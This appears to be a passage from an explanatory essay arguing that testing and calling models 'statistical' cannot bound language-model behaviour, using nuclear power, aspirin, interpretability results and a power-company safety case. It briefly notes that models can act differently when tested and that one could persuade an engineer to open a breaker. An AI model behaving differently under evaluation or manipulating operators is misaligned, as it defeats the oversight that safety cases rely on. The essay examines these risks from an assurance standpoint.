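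This understanding doesn't make nuclear power perfectly safe. At Fukushima the chain reaction stopped as intended, but a tsunami disabled the cooling and the leftover heat melted the fuel. It's also true that not everything needs to be understood in this way before people use it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see its effects in many patients. Testing alone is less adequate for language models than for aspirin, because a model can act differently when it is being tested, and rewording a prompt can make it much more capable.

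Knowledge of mechanism has given researchers a few upper bounds on what language models can do. One limits what a transformer can solve when it has to answer immediately, but it no longer applies once the model can write intermediate steps, as nearly all leading models do. Researchers have also worked out the complete procedure a small network uses for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, but they have nothing comparable for a commercial model. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, though mature safety-critical industries often have to give assurances of this kind.

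For now, the power company will find firmer limits outside the model. If nothing connects the model to the breakers, no prompt or scaffolding will let it open one by itself. It could still persuade an engineer to open one, so the company's safety case has to include the engineers.

Calling a model statistical does not establish a limit of this kind. A bigram model and Mythos 5 both assign probabilities to the next token. We can be sure that the bigram model will never break into a company's database by itself, because we know that it contains only a table of which words follow which. We can infer very little about what Mythos 5 might do from the fact that it is statistical.
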